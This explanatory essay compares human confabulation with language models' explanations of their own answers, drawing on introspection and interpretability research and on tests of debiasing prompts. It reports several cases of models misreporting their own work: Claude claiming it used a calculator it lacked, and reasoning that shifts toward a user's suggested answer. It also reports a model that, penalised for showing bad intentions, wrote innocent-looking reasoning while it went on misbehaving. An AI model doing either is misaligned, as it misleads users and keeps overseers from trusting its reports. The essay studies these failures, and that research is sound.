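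One study tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. It measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability, and also asked the model which was better English. If models had privileged access to their own internal states, a model's stated preference should match its own probabilities better than it matches those of a near-copy, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The study found instead that the more alike two models were, the better one's stated preferences matched the other's probabilities, with no extra advantage when a model was compared with itself.

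This is good evidence that *untrained* models don't use their own probabilities when asked about grammar. It doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who found an advantage only after training and on a different task. In a later paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell how randomly they are picking words. They again found no advantage for models judging themselves, but they accept that Binder and colleagues' result is evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models.

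The best way to settle the dispute would be to train a near-copy of Llama to predict Llama, but it isn't obvious what it would mean if the copy did as well as Llama itself. If an identical twin could guess someone's thoughts, we wouldn't conclude that the person had no access to them. Lindsey takes a middle position that seems right on this evidence. Models predict themselves better than other models can, by using concepts they have learned, but this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing.

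### Training people to pay attention

Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people could learn to explain themselves better. The title refers to an experiment in which people concentrating on a task failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Morris hypothesizes that people also miss some of their own mental processes because their attention is elsewhere, and would notice them if they paid attention. For example, someone estimating how common murder is might notice that they were going by how easily cases came to mind, but they would still not notice how their memory found those cases.

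If this is right, some of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson found are not permanent limits of the mind. But Morris says there is very little direct evidence for the hypothesis. Cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness training both assume something like it, and patients report becoming aware of thoughts they used to overlook. However, nobody can check those reports against what the patients were thinking, and a therapist may teach patients what sort of thoughts to expect.

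The homes and films task could test the idea, because it compares reports with actual choices. Participants in that study may have had a little of the proposed training, since the researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Without a comparison group that didn't get this instruction, we can't tell whether it helped.

Such a test would also have to check that the training improved people's reports and didn't just simplify their choices. People who know they will have to explain their choices may start basing them on a single attribute, which is easier to report. Binder and colleagues faced the same problem, because training might have made their models more predictable. They repeated the comparison on questions where the models' answers were as varied as before training, and the results held.

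### Training models on their own counterfactuals

Training for models is much more developed. Hase and Potts (2026) turned the counterfactual test into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

1. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and have the model answer the question with and without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the model's reasoning on the version with the cue and predicts its answer to the version without it.
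3. If the simulator is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If not, the model rewrites its reasoning to say openly that the cue influenced it, and the researchers keep the new version if it leads the simulator to the right prediction.
4. They train the model to produce reasoning like the faithful examples and unlike the misleading ones, then repeat the process for up to six rounds.

The method doesn't teach the model to ignore professors. A model that still defers to them passes as long as it says so.

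The score is designed so that a model can't do well by always attributing its answers to the cue. It is √(*h* × *c*), where *h* is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies as influenced, and *c* is the share of uninfluenced answers that it identifies as uninfluenced. If the reasoning always cited the cue as the cause and the simulator accepted this, *c* would be zero, and so would the score.

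Training raised this score by about 35 points. Telling the model how the test worked, or having it reason for longer, helped much less. Larger models were no more faithful before training, but they gained more from it.

The improvement did not extend to cues that argued *against* an answer. When Hase and Potts tried the method on more general changes, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, training improved the simulator's predictions by only about 2 points. These results suggest that the models mainly learned to recognise and mention a particular kind of cue, and improved only slightly at explaining their reasoning in general.

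### Does training give access or only better guesses?

A model could learn from this training that people often defer to professors, and that an answer matching the professor's on a hard question was probably influenced by the professor. Learning this rule would make the model's explanations more accurate without increasing its privileged access, because an outsider could learn the same rule.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, went beyond planted cues by collecting thousands of models' odd responses to ordinary requests and editing the requests to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

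Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, including on questions with planted hints, which they had not seen in training. Earlier methods had not generalised as widely. But better predictions alone aren't evidence of privileged access, because an outsider with the same training might have improved as much. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect.

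Access to a model's internal states may not be enough to explain its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave an outside model three tools for reading activations, including the natural language autoencoders described earlier, and none improved its predictions. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

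Other experiments suggest that training can do more than improve guesses. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), models learned to describe what their internal features represent and which parts of the input influenced their answers. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even a much more capable one. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when a model's behaviour drifted during training, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour more closely than they matched the outdated examples it was learning from, a result that memorising those examples can't explain.

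The answer seems to depend on what the model has to explain. Models trained to explain themselves have an advantage when they predict their next word or describe their internal features. The evidence is more mixed when they explain what influenced an answer, which is what a rejected loan applicant would ask about. Li and colleagues generally found an advantage for models trained to explain themselves, but GPT-4o predicted how a user's objection would affect Llama at least as well as Llama did.

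A good guess is enough for many purposes. A user who wants to know whether a professor's opinion swayed the model's answer doesn't need to know how the model arrived at its explanation. But guesses are least reliable when the cause is one few people would suspect, such as the names of a function's inputs, and that is when an explanation would be most useful.

How a model is trained may also determine which of the two it learns. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers trained models to report a simple signal in their own activations. With ordinary fine-tuning on correct reports, the models learned to give the right answer without using the signal. When the researchers intervened on the models' computation during training, the reports came to depend on the signal, presumably because the shortcut no longer gave the right answer. Most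 current methods reward a model for correct explanations, so the model can still learn such shortcuts.

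## Do the same mechanisms produce confabulation in people and in models?

A child and a pocket calculator can both add 36 and 59 to get 95, but they use different processes. People's and models' explanations could also match only in part. They might match only in behaviour, meaning what each says. They might also draw on the same kind of information, or even turn it into an explanation by the same process. The deeper the match, the more reason we have to expect that a finding about people will hold for models.

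The table compares people and models on six points that bear on this.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the choice | Usually some memory, which can be vague or mistaken | The exact text of the earlier answer, if it is still in the conversation, and stored results of earlier computation |
| Access to causes | Often know what they weighed, but miss other influences | Often name the largest influences, but miss smaller or less expected ones |
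| Source of the stated reason | Shared beliefs about causes, and memories of the decision | Explanations learned from human text, the conversation, and sometimes internal states |
| Timing of the reason | Before the choice if they deliberate, otherwise after it | Before the answer in a chain of thought, otherwise after it |
| Social or training pressure | The wish to seem sensible to whoever is asking | Training that rewards replies people like |
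| Sincerity | Usually believe what they say | Unclear whether there is any belief to express |

### Similar words

People and models both often leave out something that influenced their choice and give a reason most listeners would accept. This similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because models learn to write by predicting human text. We would expect a model to sound like a person explaining a decision, whatever happened inside it.

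Some false explanations from models are also unlike anything in the human experiments. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude sometimes claims to have run a calculation when its internal activity contains no trace of one. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, and said it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one.

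Anthropic compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, which means saying something without caring whether it is true. That would be a different failing from human confabulation, because the speaker's aim is different. Henry, the patient who said he had adopted his four children, was trying to describe his life correctly. But we can't tell from Claude's words whether it was trying to be correct.

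### Filling the gap with a common reason

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people fill gaps in their self-knowledge with commonly accepted reasons. This is the main candidate for a mechanism that people and models share. A model could easily do the same, since its training text is full of such reasons.

If this is right, speakers should give the reasons an outsider would guess and be wrong mostly when the real cause is surprising. Both patterns appear in people and, more roughly, in models. The readers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were right about the influence of good grades but wrong about subtler influences. The models that judged loans and job applications discussed good English but seldom mentioned ethnicity.

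An important similarity between the two cases is that the speaker usually has the relevant fact but lacks information connecting it to the judgment. The students remembered the word pairs, and the applicant's ethnicity was in the file that the model read. Ericsson and Simon's objection about the drowning scene also applies to the model, because the model has seen only one version of the file.

Neither people nor models tend to say "I don't know" when asked to explain themselves. Anthropic's researchers found a possible reason for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although they were studying questions about the world, not about the model itself. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude declined to answer because the name was unfamiliar. A *feature* is a pattern of activity inside the model that responds to something recognisable, such as a famous name. One group of features, which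 leads Claude to say it can't answer, appears to be active by default. Other features, which respond to familiar people such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppress this default. When the researchers artificially switched on these "known answer" features, Claude said that Batkin played chess.

The default can also fail without interference. When the researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he did not write. The "known answer" features were active, apparently because the name was familiar, even though Claude didn't have the answer.

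People's judgments about their own memory can go wrong in a similar way. Singh and colleagues cite research showing that these judgments can rest on shallow cues, such as how familiar something seems, rather than the memory itself. Of the evidence so far, this comes closest to a shared process. It might extend to self-explanation, because "why did you reject this loan?" is a familiar kind of question with many familiar answers. But nobody has shown that the features that stop Claude from guessing about Batkin play any role when it explains its own decisions.

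### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's best-known example of a false self-explanation involves arithmetic. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and traced which features led to the answer. The case is unusually informative because they could compare the model's explanation with a fairly detailed picture of the computation.

1. Some features respond to the rough size of the two numbers, and others respond to their last digits.
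2. On one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" combine to give a rough total of about 92.
3. On a parallel path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 combine to give a total ending in 5. The model seems to have memorised this, as people memorise their addition tables.
4. The two results come together. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

The rough path only needs to give an estimate between 90 and 100. Any number in that range is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105, so knowing that the last digit is 5 is enough to identify the answer.

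When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school. The researchers traced the sum again in this conversation and found the same features as before.

The explanation is partly true. Claude combined a 6 with a 9, and that determined the last digit. But the researchers found no sign of carrying, and the explanation leaves out the rough estimate that produced the 9 in 95.

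An experiment on a different task supports the traced account of the last digit. Claude was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as we would expect if the feature determines the last digit.

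The evidence against carrying is weaker. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. The method traces an approximate copy of the model, so it could have missed a weak carrying step.

Claude may also have taken the question as a request to show how the sum can be done rather than to report how it had done it. A pupil who knows by heart that 6 × 7 is 42 might likewise answer "how did you get that?" by showing how to work it out, as a teacher would want. The researchers could have tested this by asking Claude directly whether it had carried a 1 or was only demonstrating a method.

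Claude answered 36 + 59 in one word, with no written steps, so it is better compared with an adult recalling that 6 + 9 is 15 than with one adding 36 and 59 by carrying. Most adults just know that 6 + 9 is 15 and can't say how they retrieved it. If pressed, they might count up from 9, which would show that the answer is right but not how they retrieved it. An adult who carries has to hold the 1 in mind for a moment, and Ericsson and Simon would expect them to report that kind of intermediate result. Comparing Claude with that adult therefore doesn't show that people understand their own arithmetic better than models do.

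### Learning to add and learning to explain

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the school method. But no text described how it should add internally, so training produced whatever method gave the right answers.

Other models seem to have developed other methods, which also differ from the one taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix, shaped like a coiled spring. A point's position can record both the number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of last digits. The models appear to add by moving around these cycles, like the hand of a clock. On a ten-hour clock, moving forward 9 hours from 6 leads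 to 5, the last digit of 15.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that, during training, models became good at a decision long before they described it faithfully. Their reports then improved sharply. The delay is evidence that learning to make a decision doesn't automatically give a model the ability to explain it.

People also learn explanations from other people, which is how Nisbett and Wilson thought we acquire our beliefs about causes. But people often learn an explanation as instructions. A child who is told to "carry the one" does so, and the words then describe the child's method. Claude learned the same words as text to predict, and nothing required its own method of adding to match them.

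This limits the comparison with the nylon stockings. Nobody had taught the shoppers a procedure for choosing stockings, and they may have had no better description of their choice than "it's the best quality". For addition, Claude correctly described a procedure that people use.

Barez and colleagues offer a more general explanation. A model computes along many paths at once but has to write its explanation one word at a time, so a single explanation can describe at most one of those paths. They note that the brain also works in parallel and produces a sequential story, though they call the analogy speculative.

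Parallel computation may make complete explanations impossible, but that doesn't explain much about any particular false reason. The short sentence "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately" would have been a roughly true account of both of Claude's paths, but Claude gave a different explanation.

### When the reasons do the work

Models can also reason in words before they answer, and sometimes those words produce the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found that its written steps matched the steps in its internal activity. They compared this with the trigonometry problem in which the model worked backwards from a user's hint.

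The researchers then varied the suggested answer in both problems. In the trigonometry problem, Claude's reasoning always changed to reach whatever answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, it always found the right root, despite some second-guessing. So the same model can reason honestly on one problem and rationalise on another, perhaps depending on whether it can do the calculation. We shouldn't expect a single mechanism to produce all of a model's explanations, let alone people's as well.

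Written steps can be unnecessary even when they are correct. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144. The model still answered 12, presumably because it could get there in other ways. In another experiment, models that could first write rows of meaningless dots solved problems they had previously failed, because the extra tokens gave them more computation.

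People also reason in words, on paper or under their breath, and sometimes depend on it, so producing an answer by writing out reasons isn't unique to models. A more important difference is that researchers can edit a model's reasoning and run it again to test directly whether the stated reasons affected its answer. They can't delete a thought from someone's memory to see if the person still reaches the same conclusion, so they usually have to infer whether a person's stated reasons had any effect.

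### Reasons that please

A speaker might give a false reason because they don't know the real one, or because listeners approve of it.

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning serves mainly to justify ourselves to other people and to persuade them, rather than to solve problems alone. If they are right, the shoppers' explanation, "it's the best quality", served its purpose by making their choice look sensible to other people, even though it failed as a report of what happened in their heads.

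The theory also predicts that people will be less critical of the reasons they give than of the reasons they hear. Mercier and several colleagues, including Johansson and Hall, tested this in 2016 by showing people one of their own earlier arguments as if it came from someone else, a method adapted from choice blindness experiments. More than half of those who didn't recognize the argument as their own rejected it.

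Training chat models may create a similar incentive, as Chua and Evans suspected. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, likewise argues that models learn to produce acceptable reasons because their trainers reward such reasons.

Direct evidence shows that such pressure can change what models write. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Baker and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for showing bad intentions in its reasoning. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while it continued to misbehave. Rewarding good reasons can therefore separate the reasons from the behaviour. But this looks more like concealment than like filling a gap, because the model's earlier reasoning had shown what it was doing.

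The comparison with Mercier and Sperber partly holds, because in both people and models something other than accuracy determines which reasons are given. But people give reasons to listeners who will meet them again. Someone who says they rejected a candidate for lack of experience will find it awkward to hire an even less experienced one next week. A model usually starts the next conversation with no record of what it said, so nobody can hold it to its reasons in the same way.

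The pressure to give pleasing reasons also acts at different times in people and models. A person may want the approval of whoever is asking, whereas habits from a model's earlier training could persist even when nobody is judging the answer. Not all training rewards pleasing reasons, since developers can train a reasoning model on mathematics by rewarding only correct final answers. But Šekrst points out that rewarding pleasing final answers can still influence the reasoning indirectly, because the same network writes both.

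### Can a model introspect at all?

Philosophers and researchers disagree about whether a model could ever report its own reasons as people sometimes can. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "introspection" means.

Sarkar (2024) takes the strongest sceptical position in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, arguing that a model asked to explain an answer just runs again and produces more text. The model has no access to information about how it produced the first answer, so its explanation can't reflect that process. Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

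Sarkar's argument fails because it depends on the claim that the information isn't available, which Lindsey's concept injections showed to be false. But Sarkar may still be right about most explanations in practice, since a model need not use the information it has. Sarkar also observes that people's explanations are useful even though they rarely describe the workings of their brains. By that standard, Claude could be blamed for describing the wrong method, but hardly for leaving out its features.

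*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* questions whether a model would learn to introspect. For most of its training, a model predicts text written by others, so it needs to understand people more than it needs to understand itself. In the essay's example, a model predicts the next message in an online discussion about mental imagery. If the message begins "When I try to examine my visual perception, I", the model should continue with what that user would write. The model's own internal states are irrelevant to this prediction, and nothing teaches it that "I" refers to the model.

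This is a good reason not to expect introspection by default, and it fits Binder and colleagues' finding that models were poor at predicting their own behavior before they were trained to do it. The argument is weaker for models with such training, as the essay accepts. The essay also warns that a model that learns to report one kind of internal state may not be able to report any others. That could help explain why models are better at predicting their next word than at explaining what influenced them.

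Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have privileged access to its own state, and it must represent that state *as* its own. A model that calls a review "angry" uses an internal representation of anger, but that alone does not count as introspection. Similarly, a simple alarm could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too high, and it would often be right without understanding what it was reporting.

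They then re-examined earlier experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, models had to classify how strongly a false statement in the prompt, such as "Rome is the capital of France", competed with their existing knowledge. Google's Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time on one version of the task. A simple classifier given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. The classifier probably learned from more examples, but its success shows that the task didn't require access to the model's internal states.

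Singh and colleagues gave four open models a new version of Lindsey's test. In some trials, they injected a concept into the model's activations. In others, they used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept. The models often reported an injection when only the prompt had been used, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models were detecting something unusual, not an injection in particular.

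People would often fail too if they had to identify the cause of their state. Someone can know they feel uneasy without knowing whether the cause is too much coffee or an upcoming exam. Nisbett and Wilson distinguished knowing a state from knowing its cause in this way. The models' confusion is good evidence that they don't know what caused their unusual state, but weaker evidence that they don't represent the state at all. However, a model could also react to an unusual state without representing it as its own.

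Lindsey also requires a model to register its own state internally before reporting it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested this by examining a model's internals as it reported where an injection had occurred. The results suggest that the model processes information about the injection and then regulates whether to express it, which is more than the simple alarm does. But detecting and reporting an injection is still far from knowing why one rejected a loan.

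### A thinner definition

Other philosophers prefer a definition that more systems could meet. Kammerer and Frankish define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. Comsa and Shanahan defend a similar "lightweight" account, in which a system introspects if an internal state causes an accurate report of itself. These definitions leave open whether the system is conscious. They also allow for forms of introspection unlike our own, which seems sensible if we want to study animals and machines.

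Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that such definitions are too thin and gives three objections.

- Introspection needs someone who lasts from one moment to the next. A chatbot seems to be a single speaker, but different computers may process different parts of a conversation. A fictional character's diary can read like introspection even though the character doesn't exist.
- People can't mistake whose mental state they are introspecting. If I feel sad, I may be wrong about the reason, but I can't be wrong about who feels sad. A model often relies on text that would tell it just as much about another model.
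- Many systems monitor themselves and adjust their behaviour without introspecting. A definition that includes all of them no longer picks out anything special.

The second objection has some experimental support. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, models were often about as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Lindsey's concept injections show that a model's answers can also depend on private information, but those answers can still be wrong about who produced a word.

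These objections matter most if we want to know whether a model has self-knowledge or whether its reports are evidence of consciousness. They matter much less to a rejected loan applicant. If a model correctly reports that the applicant's address changed its decision, the report is useful whether or not a lasting subject produced it. The thin definition suits that purpose because it requires a report to depend on what happened.

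### Is the self a story too?

In other theories, people's sense of themselves is partly a story. Šekrst draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described the self as a "center of narrative gravity". A centre of gravity helps us describe how an object behaves, though it isn't a physical part of the object. Dennett thought the self was a similarly useful fiction, produced by a brain that tells stories about what it is doing. Gazzaniga's interpreter provides some of the evidence for this view.

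Šekrst argues that a chain of thought has a similar structure. An internal process produces the answer, and the fluent account that accompanies it doesn't fully describe that process. Šekrst doesn't claim that models are conscious, but argues that if narrative theories are right, our limited view of our own mental processes is part of what makes us conscious. Training a model to report its processes accurately would then remove a feature that counts toward consciousness under those theories.

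Accurate self-reports don't always require access to the reasoning they describe. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude forms an internal representation of Texas and then answers "Austin". When researchers replaced that representation with one of California, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude explained that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, the explanation would be true. But as Šekrst points out, Claude could have learned both the reasoning and the explanation from the same texts, without using the reasoning to produce the explanation.

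The comparison with narrative theories seems too loose to show much about models. A system can easily produce a false or incomplete account of its own workings, as a car with a broken fuel gauge does. Narrative theories emphasise a story that ties a life together. Marya Schechtman holds that an experience belongs to a person because they can fit it into the story they tell about themselves. A model's explanation of a single loan decision, which it won't remember in its next conversation, doesn't tie a life together in this way. Narrative theories are also disputed as accounts of people, since Galen Strawson denies that having a self requires a story.

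People's explanations of themselves can shape what they do next. Strandberg and colleagues' participants, for example, kept opinions that they had only been tricked into defending. Models might also come to resemble their own explanations. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to behave as their explanations describe, even if the explanations were false at first. In that case, though, the developers would have made the change, not the model.

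### What evidence would decide?

The addition case suggests a good test of whether a model can report its own process. Researchers could prepare two copies of a model that give the same answers to sums but use different methods, then ask each copy how it got its answers. An outsider who saw only the text would have to give the same explanation for both. If both copies reliably described their own methods, they would have to be using internal information.

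Even if a newer Claude correctly said that it estimates the total and works out the last digit separately, that wouldn't be enough to show introspection. Anthropic published that account in 2025, so a later model could have learned it from the article, just as the earlier model picked up its false explanation from text it had read.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes a rule much like the observer test, under which an explanation has to be better than a plausible reason written from knowledge of the decision alone. Wang writes about models that explain *people's* decisions, but the rule applies to self-explanation too.

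Researchers could test the same model before and after the training that rewards pleasing replies to find out whether gap-filling or training pressure makes it leave out a reason. If the model leaves out ethnicity before this training, the omission probably comes from human text or from a lack of access. If the omission appears only afterwards, the reward is the more likely cause. The model may not follow questions well before this training, so the researchers would have to give it a few examples of the task.

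The dispute over whether models introspect needs evidence from inside the model. Singh and colleagues want researchers to show that the part of the computation that monitors a state is separate from the part that produces it. Researchers could then disable the monitoring and check whether the model makes the same decisions but can no longer report on them. If it does, that would meet Singh and colleagues' second condition. Zakharova, whose first objection is about what kind of thing a model is, could accept every measurement and still deny that anyone was introspecting.

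Whether people and models share a process is harder to settle, mainly because the human process is less well understood. Nisbett and Wilson found that people explaining their own behavior make the same mistakes as observers. That supports a claim about the information people use, but it doesn't show how the brain turns a shared belief into a confident memory of having had a reason. Researchers have traced how one model adds two numbers, but nobody has traced how a shopper comes to say that the stockings on the right were the best.

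## Do human debiasing methods work on language models?

A debiasing method is a procedure meant to reduce a systematic error or prejudice in judgment. It may reduce the bias, get the person or model to report it, do both, or do neither. Suppose a bank discovers that a loan officer favours applicants from the officer's own home town. Hiding applicants' addresses would make the decisions fairer without teaching the officer anything about their own judgment. If the bank instead got the officer to write "the address swayed me" in the file, the explanations would be more accurate but the decisions would be as unfair as before.

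Hase and Potts trained models to give better reports. Psychologists have mostly tried to improve people's decisions, and researchers have recently tested several of their methods on language models.

### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave students two studies of capital punishment, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents tend to find the study on their own side more convincing, and to become more extreme after reading both. Telling the students to be as objective as possible did not prevent this. It did help to tell them to keep asking themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

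*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) describes a related experiment by Herzog and Hertwig on factual estimates. People made an estimate, thought of reasons why it might be wrong, and then made another. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy about ten times as much as it did when people just guessed twice.

Hills tried a short version of this method on ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o. After the model answered a question, he asked, "Could you be wrong?" He reports three cases.

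- He told the model to assign the name Sara or John to each of 14 words and to write nothing else. It gave Sara all seven words about family and John all seven about work. After the follow-up question, it said it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list.
- He asked about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that other researchers had invented to test whether models admit ignorance. The model picked the patient most at risk and justified its choice. After the follow-up, it said the disorder appeared to be fictional.
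- He asked about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people with more options choose less often or are less satisfied. The model presented the effect as established, although an analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect near zero. After the follow-up, it mentioned the controversy.

Hills ran each case more than ten times and got consistent results, and he found much the same with models from three other companies. But he didn't score the replies. The first answer also deserved criticism in every case, so we don't know what the models would have said after a good one. Most of the models in Wu's experiment gave up their choice when a user simply objected, so a model might well find fault with a correct answer too. Herzog and Hertwig could show that their method worked because they measured the accuracy of all the estimates, including those that were right at first.

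In the two-name example, the question led the model to report a bias but did not change the list. The report is probably true, but anyone who saw all the family words next to "Sara" would say the same thing, so by the observer test it is not evidence of privileged access.

A single rejected loan application contains no such pattern, so if ethnicity had changed the decision, neither the model nor an outsider could tell by rereading the reply. Detecting the bias by asking "could you be wrong?" would be much harder there, and Hills didn't test it.

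### Warning people about bias

People who think they are already objective have little reason to try harder. People tend to see the effects of bias in others but not in themselves, which Emily Pronin and her colleagues called the *bias blind spot*. In a later sample of more than 600 Americans, over 85% said they were less biased than the average American, and only one person said they were more biased.

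Pronin and Kugler (2007) traced this to introspection. People judge whether others are biased by looking at their behavior, but they look for a biased motive in their own thoughts when they judge themselves. Since they are usually unaware of what biases them, they find nothing and conclude that they were fair. The researchers also recorded people thinking aloud about whether bias had affected their answers. The speakers convinced themselves that it probably hadn't, but listeners were not persuaded.

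Pronin and Kugler reduced the blind spot by having students read an article about how often people are unaware of what influences them. These students no longer rated themselves as less biased than their peers. This self-assessment is more accurate, but it doesn't tell the students which of their judgments were wrong, and it doesn't necessarily improve those judgments. For example, Huang, Zhang and colleagues note in *CogBias* (2026) that people's estimates drift towards an irrelevant number they have just seen, even after a warning.

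Practice seems to help more. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people play a computer game that gave them feedback on their biases. Two months later, the players still had a smaller blind spot and did better on tests of two other biases.

In Hills's examples, ChatGPT admitted to stereotyping as soon as he asked, so it showed no sign of a blind spot. But a model loses nothing by admitting to prejudice, whereas a person may lose listeners' respect.

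### Taking the bias out of the question

*Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain warning with a longer procedure modelled on advice to doctors to recognise a bias, analyse it and then correct for it. The researchers took finance, medicine and law questions with two possible answers and added sentences that favoured the wrong one. One sentence stated that 70% of the questions had that answer, and another that most people believed it. In a third, wrongly choosing the other answer would bring severe punishment, but choosing the favoured one would bring none.

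The procedure has the model work on the question before answering it.

1. The model splits the question into sentences and decides whether each one contains a bias.
2. If it finds any, it names the kind of bias.
3. It rewrites the question to remove the bias, then starts again from the first step.
4. When it finds no more bias, it answers the rewritten question.

The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, out of 100 in each condition.

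| Added text | Finance: no help | Finance: warning | Finance: rewriting | Medicine: no help | Medicine: warning | Medicine: rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "70% of answers" | 88 | 91 | 95 | 62 | 69 | 90 |
| Majority opinion | 87 | 94 | 93 | 63 | 90 | 91 |
| Threat of punishment | 52 | 53 | 96 | 4 | 14 | 90 |
| All three | 19 | 50 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 88 |

The warning helped a lot against majority opinion in medicine, but barely at all against the threat. Rewriting helped in every condition. It removes the misleading sentence before the model answers, like hiding an address from a loan officer. A doctor who has already read a misleading note has to discount it while deciding. Lyu and colleagues borrowed the steps of the human method, but the model doesn't have to do this discounting, which is the hardest part.

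Moreover, some of these errors are probably not biases. Someone who is told that 70% of the answers are B, and has no reason to distrust this, should lean towards B. Avoiding an answer that carries a severe punishment can be sensible too. The added sentences were misleading only because the researchers made them so, and a model that deleted every such sentence would sometimes throw away good evidence.

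The procedure also depends on the model identifying what could bias its answer. A sentence about what most people think is easy to spot, but an applicant's religion is an ordinary fact in a loan file, and a model with an unverbalized bias might fail to flag it.

Lyu and colleagues also tested showing models examples of biased and unbiased answers. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on the finance questions from 62% to 70%, but cut GPT-4o's from 61.5% to 24.5%.

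### When an instruction backfires

Huang and colleagues tested a general instruction on a much wider range of biases. In one scenario, a manager estimates how likely a new product is to fail, sometimes after reading that another company's product failed recently. The researchers told GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to "think carefully" and to consider only objective facts and expected outcomes. They then checked whether each model's answer matched the one it had given without the extra detail.

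Across 30 judgment biases, the instruction lowered this score by an average of 4.4 percentage points. It helped most with the *illusion of control*, people's tendency to overestimate their influence over events, raising the score from 16.5% to 24.2%. It did the most harm with *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards, lowering the score from 42.8% to 21.8%.

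The evidence that these methods can do harm is stronger than the evidence that they help. There were about 300 answers for each bias, 100 from each model. With so few answers, the best of 30 results could be 7.7 points above zero by chance, but a fall of 21 points is far too large to be explained that way.

However, the fall in the score may not mean that the models became more biased. The score measures agreement with an earlier answer, which the published examples suggest the models gave without the instruction. If so, an instruction that made the models more cautious in general would lower the score even if the extra detail had no more influence than before. Huang and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the instruction interferes with rules of thumb that work well for questions about money and time.

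Their largest success is also hard to interpret, because some of the improvement may come from shuffling the options. On opinion questions, the models picked the first option about 78% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. With debiasing, a score for ignoring position rose by 40.5 points. But in the example they give, the debiased version adds a statement that the options are in random order and also reorders them. A model that always chose "get better" would seem to favour the first position when that option came first, but not after the researchers moved it.

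Other tests of debiasing prompts have had similarly uneven results. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that no debiasing prompt consistently stopped a model's existing social biases from carrying over into its answers. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026), which tests a one-line warning against "any cognitive bias", cautions that its results on cheap and open models may not hold for the most capable reasoning models. The same caution applies to the results that Lyu, Huang and their colleagues got with older models.

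### Breaking the prejudice habit

Patricia Devine and her colleagues regard prejudice as a habit that people can break with practice. In their 2012 experiment, 91 students took a test of implicit racial bias, which measures how quickly people pair Black and White faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. The researchers then told some of the students their scores and taught them five ways to counter stereotypes in daily life. Two months later, these students showed less implicit bias than those who had only taken the test.

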